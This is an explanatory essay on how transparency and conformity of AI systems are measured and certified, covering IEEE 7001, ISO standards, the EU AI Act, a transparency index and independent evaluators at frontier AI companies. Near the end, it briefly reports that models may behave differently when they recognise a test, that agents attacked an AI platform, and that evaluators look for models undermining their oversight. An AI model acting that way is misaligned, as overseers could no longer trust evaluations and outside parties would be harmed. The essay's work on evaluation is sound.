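People use "transparency" for at least four things: telling people that they are dealing with AI, documenting a system, explaining a particular output, and keeping logs of what the system did. A company can be good at one and poor at another. For example, its chatbot might tell every user it is a machine, while the company publishes nothing about its training data. A standard therefore has to specify which of these it covers before anyone can measure transparency.

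### What a tester can count

Notices are the easiest to test. A laboratory can open 299 conversations with a chatbot, the same number of tests as for the label reader, and check that a notice appears before the first reply. Some companies also put hidden marks in AI-generated images so that software can recognise the images. A tester can crop, compress and screenshot 1,000 marked images and count how many a detector still recognises. Running the detector on ordinary photographs gives its false alarm rate.

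Documentation suits a checklist. There is no sampling error, although two readers may disagree about whether a vague sentence counts.

An explanation needs two tests, one for whether it matches what the system did and one for whether the reader understands it. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason. A tester can raise the income, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. If it rarely changes across many such applications, low income was at most part of the reason. Testing whether customers understand the explanation is slower and costs more because it has to involve customers.

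To test logs, a laboratory could stage 50 incidents with known causes, give the logs to an investigator who doesn't know the causes, and count how many she identifies. Checking that a log file exists takes much less work, but the file may omit the event that explains the incident.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels

The most direct attempt to make transparency measurable is IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard for autonomous systems, including care robots, driverless vehicles and chatbots. Its general principle, according to IEEE, is that it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the drafters' approach, but it describes the last draft, so details may differ in the published standard.

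The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and meaningful to the person receiving it. Since people need different information, the draft has a separate scale for each of five groups:

- users
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certifiers
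- accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses

Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. The assessor checks whether the feature required for a level is present, so there is no error rate to estimate. For the public, level 1 requires the system to identify itself as a machine. For lawyers, level 1 requires evidence about the manufacturer's quality management, and level 2 adds an assessment of ethical risks. Level 1 was set at what well-designed systems already had or could easily add. The higher levels are deliberately harder, and some required techniques that were still research topics in 2021.

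The result is a profile of levels for each group, with no total score. For example, Winfield and colleagues give an imaginary robot teddy bear levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public, and level 2 for each of the other groups.

### A care robot that misses a fall

Suppose a resident of a nursing home falls, and the robot that should sound an alarm does nothing. The table applies the draft's levels for users and accident investigators to this case.

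| Level | What users have | What accident investigators have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual describing what the robot does when someone falls | A recording of the room, which shows the fall and the robot standing still |
| 2 | An interactive simulation of the same behaviour | A timestamped log of sensor readings, commands and outputs, which shows that the camera worked and the alarm never sounded |
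| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions, such as classing the resident as seated |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if I fell down?" | The reasons for those decisions, such as mistaking a floor cushion for a chair |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for viewing the log |

The investigators' levels build on one another. At level 2, the investigators can rule out a broken camera but can't explain the silence. At level 4, they have a good idea of what the manufacturer needs to fix. Level 3 requires a standard log format, and in 2021 none existed for robots in general. Benchmarking work has since made a little progress on this. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) mentions a draft open specification for an "Ethical Black Box" for social robots, the equivalent of an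 aircraft's flight recorder.

The users' levels don't build on one another. A robot can reach level 4 without a manual, so an assessor has to list every level the robot meets, such as "users 1 and 4".

Levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics when Winfield and colleagues wrote. A manufacturer can now connect a language model to a robot and get a fluent answer to either question, but the answer may not match what the control software did. The feature is therefore easy to supply, but it is hard to meet the draft's condition that the information be honest.

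Level 4 answers are easier to check for honesty than level 3 answers. If the robot answers that it would sound the alarm after a fall, a laboratory can stage 299 falls and count the times it doesn't. A level 3 answer explains why the robot acted as it did, and because the cause is inside the software, checking the answer requires access to the software or experiments like the one with the loan application.

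The rule for compliance is very weak. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and Winfield and colleagues note that practically every robot already comes with a manual. They warn that just calling a system "compliant" would be misleading and want its full profile reported instead. They also want manufacturers to choose target levels by assessing what harm the system could do. The developer again sets the threshold, so a buyer should ask for the profile and decide which levels the job requires.

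### Vocabulary, guidance and requirements

ISO/IEC 12792, an International Standard from November 2025, is a taxonomy, or organised list, of information that an organisation might disclose about an AI system. It covers the system as a whole, the models inside it, the datasets behind them and the system's context, such as its environmental effects. An organisation that builds a product on someone else's model can refer to the model's existing documentation and write its own for the rest.

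The standard names these items but does not require anyone to disclose them all. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), the identical European edition, states that they "do not necessarily apply to all use cases and systems". Source code may be proprietary, a contract may prevent an organisation from naming a dataset's funder, and publishing what data labellers earned may invade their privacy. These exceptions are sensible, but an organisation can also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each disclosure for itself, so two companies could both use the taxonomy while one publishes ten times as much as the other.

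A shared vocabulary still helps, because a contract or another standard can make parts of it binding. A hospital could require a supplier to provide everything listed under "functional limitations" and "functional correctness", and suppliers in different countries would know what the hospital meant. The European edition obliged national standards bodies in 34 countries to adopt the text by May 2026 and withdraw any conflicting standards.

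ISO/IEC TS 6254, on explainability, is also mostly guidance. It describes approaches and methods that "can be used" to meet people's needs for explanations (ISO/IEC, 2025). This wording does not require anyone to use them.

The European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, is much firmer. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, sent to enquiry in May 2026, states that an AI system "shall" be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. An "event" includes something expected that doesn't happen, which would cover the care robot's alarm failing to sound.

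The provider must also choose a level of traceability that suits the hazards it has identified. If a possible harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to discover the harm and trace its cause, which could take years if software misses a tumour on a scan. Further requirements apply to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, including records of the reference database and of the people who reviewed the results.

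The draft's definition of traceability is close to a test. An authority or the provider must be able to use the logs to reconstruct a "sufficient account" of how the system was working, to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient", but staged incidents could be used to set one.

The draft's normative references include ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging that was itself at the final draft stage in May 2026. Anyone following the European standard must therefore also follow some or all of the international one. A second part, prEN 18229-2, covers transparency more generally, and CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as containing both requirements and guidance.

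| Document | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Published 2021 | Requirements, arranged in levels |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Published November 2025 | Vocabulary |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published September 2025 | Guidance on methods |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in May 2026 | Logging, with content that prEN 18229-1 makes binding |
| prEN 18229-1 | At enquiry from May 2026 | Requirements for logging |
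| prEN 18229-2 | European draft | Requirements and guidance on transparency |

CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1. That would leave providers of high-risk systems such as hiring software about six months before their duties begin.

### Scoring companies out of 100

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the best-known measure of documentation, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which isn't a standard. It scores companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth a point each. In the latest edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

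For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers independently scored each of 13 companies on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and discussed the rest until they reached a consensus. The companies could then respond, and the average score rose by 9.7 points as they clarified or added information.

The scorers' agreement looks good even after correcting for chance. Before the companies responded, the average score was about 31, so two scorers awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about 57% of the time. The corrected agreement is roughly 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.52 in the review of benchmarks by Bean and colleagues.

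Searching for the information probably introduced more error than scoring it. Six companies didn't submit reports, so the researchers searched for their disclosures and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. A company can therefore score zero on an indicator because neither search found what it had disclosed.

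| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Highest score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, researchers compiled six |

The indicators were the same in 2023 and 2024, but much of the rise in the mean came from asking companies to submit reports, so the means are not reliable evidence that companies opened up and then closed again. Some of the rise was a real gain in transparency, because companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

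The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. The companies changed too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the four newcomers scores of 32 (DeepSeek), 26 (Alibaba), 14 (xAI) and 14 (Midjourney). Without them the mean would be about 49, so the newcomers account for about half of the 17-point drop. Of the companies the researchers approached, 30% agreed to submit reports, down from 74%.

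Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Still, readers can't tell from the mean scores alone how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less. Whoever revises a standard's checklist should score some companies on both the old and new versions, so that readers can separate changes in disclosure from changes in the checklist.

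The spread between companies is more informative. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each in the same year. Commercial pressure may explain why most companies say little about their training data, but IBM got every point for disclosing what goes into a model, so at least some businesses can disclose this much.

### Duties in law

Some legal duties are specific enough to test. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also requires a visible label on deepfakes and a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content. The EU began enforcing the Act's transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

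A regulator can count missing notices, but the duty to mark content is less exact. Article 50 requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, without specifying how many marks must survive cropping or compression. A voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content sets out practical steps for meeting the duty. EUbusiness reports that more than 180 organisations had signed it by August.

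Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that cover, among other things, the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used, known risks, and how to collect its logs. An auditor can check that each item is included. The instructions must also be clear and comprehensible to the organisations using the system, and the system must be transparent enough for them to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A checklist cannot establish whether these two requirements are met, because that depends on what readers do with the information.

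Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties to give certain documentation to authorities or to companies that build on their models, and to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The EU's AI Office has issued a template for the summary, which makes it much easier to check whether a summary is detailed enough. The code of practice for these providers encourages them to consider publishing the rest of their documentation, but Wan and colleagues note that it can't require this.

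China's rules on labels are more exact, so two laboratories should have no trouble agreeing on whether a file conforms. The mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025, in force since September 2025, requires the text height of a visible label on an image to be at least 5% of the image's shortest side, which is 54 pixels on an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. A label at the start of a video must last at least two seconds. The file's metadata must also record that AI produced the content and identify the service that made it.

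The numbers have a weakness in construct validity, though. A label is meant to make viewers aware that AI made the content, but someone who starts watching a video halfway through will miss a two-second label at the beginning. Article 50 is closer to this purpose, since it requires information to be "clear and distinguishable", but testing that takes an experiment. A committee could combine the two approaches by showing differently labelled videos to a few hundred people, asking them afterwards whether AI had made what they saw, and writing the smallest label that worked into the standard. Companies would then have a simple number to follow that is based on evidence.

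### Complete disclosure that doesn't help

A company could disclose everything on a checklist without helping its readers. The information might be false, too technical for them to understand, or irrelevant to their decisions.

The index is vulnerable to all three problems. IBM got a point for stating that its model cost about $10 million to build. The researchers score what companies disclose and don't audit their accounts, so a false figure would have earned the same point, though there is no particular reason to doubt IBM's. All points also count equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing the organisation chart of its AI teams as for publishing its evaluation of the model's risks.

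Outsiders can check some disclosures by repeating the evaluations. Of the 13 companies in the index, 12 published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let others reproduce them. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell how inflated the scores are. A standard could reasonably require companies to release the code and prompts and to report the overlap. Repeating a test won't reveal whether a company has described its training data or costs honestly. Checking those claims depends on how much access outside evaluators get.

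Standard templates help readers notice missing information because it shows up as an empty box. Many companies already publish "model cards", short documents about a model, but each company decides what to include. Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. But templates can also encourage companies to paste in the same safe sentences every year, so they work best when they require numbers or yes-or-no answers.

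Researchers can directly measure whether people understand a disclosure. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire in English, German and Italian on how transparent people find a robot, including whether they find it explainable, legible and predictable. This gives researchers in different countries a common scale, but it measures perceived transparency, and people can feel that they understand a robot when they don't. For a standard, it would be safer to ask people what the robot will do next and count the correct answers.

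### Whether explanations improve decisions

The most demanding test is whether people make better decisions with the information than without it. Several experiments have tested explanations this way, with mixed results.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some participants could see how a simple model reached its figure, while others saw only the figure. Those who could see how it worked were better at predicting what the model would do but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The visible model was more transparent by most definitions, but it made people's judgement worse in the cases where transparency should matter most.

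In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on judging the tone of reviews and answering law school admission questions. The advice helped, but adding explanations didn't help further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Winfield and colleagues had the same worry about IEEE 7001, and listed over-confidence among its unsolved problems.

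Explanations that make an AI's answers easier to check can help people catch its mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested route quick to verify, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. This suggests that a hospital program should highlight the part of the scan behind its diagnosis, which a doctor can inspect, rather than list the weights of 40 variables.

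There is less evidence on documentation. Karen Boyd (2021) gave machine-learning engineers a dataset with ethical problems, and gave some of them a datasheet, a structured description of where the data came from. Her paper *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* reports that the datasheet helped engineers recognise the problems. The study was small, and engineers who notice a problem may not fix it.

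A standard that used such experiments would have to count two kinds of mistake separately: rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice. Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with advice that is right 80 times. Without explanations, they accept 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, and get 74 answers correct. With explanations, they trust the advice more, accepting 95% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice, and get 81 correct. Their score rises even though they catch only five of the 20 errors instead of ten. If the advice were right only 60 times in 100, the same change in behaviour would lower their score from 68 to 67.

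A test that reported only the total would therefore give higher scores to explanations that made people trust an accurate system more. It is better to measure both how often people reject wrong advice and how often they accept right advice. This requires the laboratory to include many cases in which the system is wrong, the cases that a developer choosing its own demonstration is most likely to leave out.

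## Checking that a system meets a standard

A developer that tests its own product can leave out cases where it expects the product to fail, so a buyer needs to know who ran a test as well as the result. ISO and IEC use the term "conformity assessment" for any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Their vocabulary, ISO/IEC 17000, distinguishes assessment by the supplier (first-party), by the customer (second-party) and by an independent body (third-party).

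The developer of the label reader from the earlier example can test it quickly, with full access to the software, and sign a declaration that it conforms. But the developer also wants it to pass. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of most kinds of high-risk system, including hiring software, may assess themselves this way.

A hospital has better incentives, because its own patients would get the wrong doses if the system made mistakes. It can also test on photographs from its own wards. But every hospital would have to repeat the work, and a small clinic probably couldn't afford to.

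An independent laboratory can test a system once for all buyers. But the developer usually chooses and pays the laboratory, so a lenient one may attract more business than a strict one.

### Accreditation, test reports and certificates

Accreditation is meant to reduce that problem. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, examines the organisations that do the checking. Its assessors review their records, watch their staff at work and confirm that they meet the relevant standard, which is ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems. Accreditation has a stated scope, so a laboratory accredited to test toys can't use that accreditation to vouch for a label reader.

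A test report and a certificate give a buyer different information. In a report, the laboratory records what it tested, how, when and with what result, for example that version 2.3 made no errors on 299 photographs on 4 March. It may leave the reader to judge whether that result is good enough. A certificate is a formal decision that something meets a set of requirements, and it is usually valid for a fixed period under certain conditions. A program with no errors in 299 tests and one with no errors in 5,000 could get identical certificates, so the report is often more useful to a buyer who can get it.

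### What a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 covers

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must have policies, responsibilities and a way of handling risk. It must also consider how its systems could affect people and society, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and reporting concerns. The organisation compares its own controls with the list and justifies any it leaves out. One control, on testing, requires the organisation to document how it verifies and validates its AI systems and the criteria it uses.

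An auditor from a certification body first reads the organisation's documents and judges whether it is ready for the second stage. In that stage, the auditor interviews staff and checks the records for a sample of systems. For a hiring tool, she might ask who approved the impact assessment, what the bias tests showed and what the organisation did about any failures. Certificates last three years, and auditors return at least once a year.

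These steps come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to all management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI. IEC (2025) says it is meant to support the competence, consistency and reliability of the bodies that do these audits. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body, EVS, mentions ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI is particularly challenging to audit. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as criteria, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025). A buyer therefore has some assurance that an auditor accredited on this basis knows about AI, but the auditor doesn't have to run the model.

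Large companies took up ISO/IEC 42001 quickly. Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in January 2025, both before the AI-specific rules for auditors existed. The total number of certified organisations is harder to establish because certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), BSI's page on the British edition of the auditing standard, still calls this a "new certification market".

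A certificate contains no direct information about error rates. Each company sets its own limits, so an auditor could properly certify both a company whose label reader fails on 0.1% of photographs and one whose reader fails on 5%. The second company would only have to keep good records and justify its limit, for example by explaining that a nurse checks every label. The certificate might also cover only some of a company's activities, so a buyer should check that it includes the product being sold.

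Defenders of management-system certification reply that, unlike a test result, it covers all of a company's products and stays relevant as they change. A company with no procedure for collecting complaints may never find out that its hiring tool rejects qualified women. Defenders can also cite evidence from environmental management, where Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) found in *Covenants with Weak Swords* that US facilities certified to the ISO 14001 standard reduced their pollution more than similar uncertified facilities.

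That is a good reason to expect some benefit from ISO/IEC 42001 too. However, Potoski and Prakash could test the claim only because US facilities had to report their emissions. Testing it for AI would require data on error rates, so the defenders' argument supports asking a supplier for a test report along with the certificate.

A certification scheme could require both. A scheme sets the rules for assessing one kind of product, including which requirements apply, who does the testing, how large the sample is and how long a certificate lasts. SC 42 is preparing ISO/IEC 42007, which will give a framework and guidance for developing such schemes for AI systems. Portail Qualité listed it as under development in July 2026. Because it is guidance, whoever writes each scheme will probably still decide how much testing to include.

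### Whether different testers get the same result

Accredited laboratories regularly take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. Software is easy to copy, so every laboratory can test exactly the same thing. The difficulty is that AI testers make many more choices than someone who weighs a metal bar.

The choice of automated judge can decide whether a system passes. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies break the rules, and two laboratories grade the same replies with different language models. The first model catches 95% of the bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, so its laboratory reports a violation rate of 2.9%. The second catches 85% and wrongly flags 3%, which gives 4.6%. If the limit is 4%, the chatbot passes at the first laboratory and fails at the second. Grading more replies would not fix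 this, because the gap comes from the models' different error rates.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as saying that designing such test scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". The exercise was a good way to find problems that one team might miss. But each company used its own tests, so the results don't show whether two teams following the same instructions would agree.

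A group of government institutes has come closer to answering that. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, that same month, the network used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to compare ways of testing a model's general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to add claims that a supplied text doesn't support.

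Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise in February 2025, and Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both a language model and people graded the replies.

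The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the automated judge both varied with the language and the type of harm, so a low score in Telugu could come from the model, the translation or the grading. If the institutes spread 6,000 prompts evenly, each combination of language and harm would also have only 120. With 90% of replies acceptable, the 95% interval around the difference between two languages for the same type of harm would be about 7.6 points either way, so a five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

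The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports on the tests, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The institutes used both open and closed models, and ran the tests for leaks and fraud in several languages. They focused on problems with the methods rather than on ranking the models.

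Singapore and South Korea followed up on one of those problems together. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* explains that automated and human graders can reach different verdicts because they interpret a task and its context differently. For example, an agent might email a colleague a spreadsheet that includes customers' phone numbers. Whether this is a leak depends on the colleague's job, and a grader who doesn't know what that job is has to guess. Two laboratories could therefore record the same action and disagree about whether the agent failed. A standard could prevent much of this disagreement by requiring the test to specify who may see which data.

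The exercises identified several causes of disagreement, including translation, grading and context, but none was a proficiency test in the usual sense. A committee would need many laboratories to run a fixed test repeatedly to know how much their results should be expected to differ.

### AI Verify and the assurance pilots

Singapore has also tried to make testing routine for companies. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, launched AI Verify in 2022 and released it as open-source software in 2023. AI Verify combines a checklist of processes with technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability. Companies normally run it themselves on their own computers, so the result is a first-party assessment. IMDA doesn't set pass marks, and it warns that a system tested with AI Verify may still be biased or unsafe.

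In 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the software, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The testers found that ready-made test data seldom suited the application, so they often had to create their own. They sometimes had to check the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. They also found that language models can be used to grade outputs if people check the grading carefully. A longer-running "sandbox" followed in July 2025.

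The pilots produced practical experience that could inform a standard. But when each pair designs its own tests for one application, a hospital can't use the results to compare two suppliers. The next step would be for several testers to examine the same kind of application with the same method.

### Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models have mostly arranged outside testing through private contracts. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get written approval before publishing and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay its testers, but never made payment depend on the results.

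Testers usually saw a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A developer's staff may use a model long before the public does, and the danger can depend on how well the developer monitors it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

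In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Сизов (2026) quotes the main terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified.

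Evaluators can publish findings that Anthropic might not like. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but calls it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own oversight. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI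 has declined to confirm something.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the conditions. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares Transluce's and METR's terms with normal practice at a laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025.

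| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Accredited laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI decides on further requests | Whatever the test method requires |
| Publication | METR publishes, with no veto | Transluce publishes, but not results on internal-only models | The client usually gets the report and decides who sees it |
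| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information | The client gets the full results |
| Method | An investigation for each report | A review of OpenAI's tests, plus some of Transluce's own | A validated method, with an estimate of uncertainty where relevant |
| Check on the evaluator | No accreditation | No accreditation, though Transluce will document its conditions under a standard called AEF-1 | Regular visits from an accreditation body |

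The evaluators are in some ways more independent of their clients than a laboratory would be. Accredited laboratories routinely charge their clients and keep the results private. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, will publish a report, and will give an unredacted version to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

An accredited laboratory has the advantage in method because its staff must show that a test works before relying on it and keep enough records for someone to repeat it. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed expertise and repeatable tests alongside access. Comparing Anthropic's models with OpenAI's from these reports would be difficult because the evaluators have different access and investigate different questions. OpenAI acknowledged in NPR's *OpenAI announces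 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

Critics doubt that the arrangements are independent enough. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's social ties to AI companies would probably disqualify some of its staff under the rules for financial auditors, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

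The second of Gyges' objections seems stronger to me than the first.

Few people have the skills to evaluate AI systems, and excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might leave nobody to do it. Letting a company choose its evaluators is harder to defend than allowing those friendships. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. A law could take away a company's choice of evaluators, which accreditation alone could not do.

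Accreditation would also be premature for much of this work. Assessors can check whether a laboratory follows a validated method, but no such method exists for testing whether a model would undermine its developer's oversight. For now, an open-ended investigation is probably better for that question. Accreditation could start with narrower measurements, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to a fixed set of prompts.

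### When a certified system changes

A test result applies to the version the laboratory tested. For a chatbot, that includes the model, its standing instructions, its safety filters and settings such as how long it reasons. A provider can change any of these without changing the product's name, so a certificate should identify them all and specify which changes end its validity.

The safest rule is to repeat the full test after every update, but repeated testing can fail good products. Suppose a developer updates a label reader monthly, its true failure rate stays at 0.1%, and the laboratory repeats the 299-photograph test with new photographs each time. The chance of passing all 12 tests in a year is under 3%. With the larger test, which allows two failures in 628 photographs, the chance is about 73%, but the laboratory needs more than 7,500 photographs a year.

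A cheaper option is to test only for differences. The laboratory could run the old and new versions on 5,000 fresh photographs and ask the pharmacists to check only those where the answers differ. If ten answers differ, the failure rate on those photographs can't have risen by more than 0.2 percentage points. Small increases can add up over many updates, so the laboratory should still run a full test from time to time. The method also works poorly for chatbots, because the same version can word its reply differently each time.

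Regulators can also agree on permitted changes in advance. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets medical device makers submit a plan for future changes along with the product. This approach works best when the plan includes the test each new version must pass.

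Evaluators can also test on a schedule. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a four-week window. Scheduled testing can catch a risky model before its release, but a developer might introduce a worse one the day after the window closes. A standard could combine the two approaches by requiring a full test at least once a year and a test for differences after each update. The developer would have to report every change to the laboratory.

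## What makes a standard usable in many countries

A developer whose system passes a full test in South Korea may have to pay to repeat it in Germany, depending on how far the two countries recognise the same standard. Companies and officials often call a standard "globally recognised", which can mean at least four things.

| Strength of recognition | What countries share | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
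| Shared vocabulary | Names and definitions | ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terms, ISO/IEC 12792 on transparency information |
| Identical national adoption | The whole text, under a national number | TR 24027 on bias in Singapore, TS 12791 on unwanted bias in Europe |
| Reference in law | A legal duty or advantage for those who follow the text | NIST's risk framework in Texas, the planned European standards for the AI Act |
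| Mutual acceptance of test results | A test in one country counts in another | Apparently none yet for robustness, fairness or transparency |

Vocabulary has spread furthest. The EU and the drafters of Brazil's AI bill took the OECD's definition of an AI system almost word for word. But agreement on terms still has gaps. The EU and the United States published a joint list of AI terms in 2023 without defining AI itself.

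Countries have many documents they could adopt. In 2025 ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and others launched a database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. Laws that refer to such documents seem much rarer. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives a defence to companies that find a violation through their own internal review, if they substantially comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one. China's labelling standard is legally binding, but only in China.

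ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. National accreditation bodies have agreements to trust one another's work, so a buyer in one country can often rely on a management-system certificate issued in another. This gives ISO/IEC 42001 the widest practical recognition of any AI standard, even though it contains no error rates.

Countries can also accept each other's tests without sharing a standard. A laboratory in Seoul could test a product against German requirements if Germany trusted the laboratory. The AI Act allows this by letting the EU authorise assessment bodies in countries with which it has an agreement.

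### Identical adoption and mapping tables

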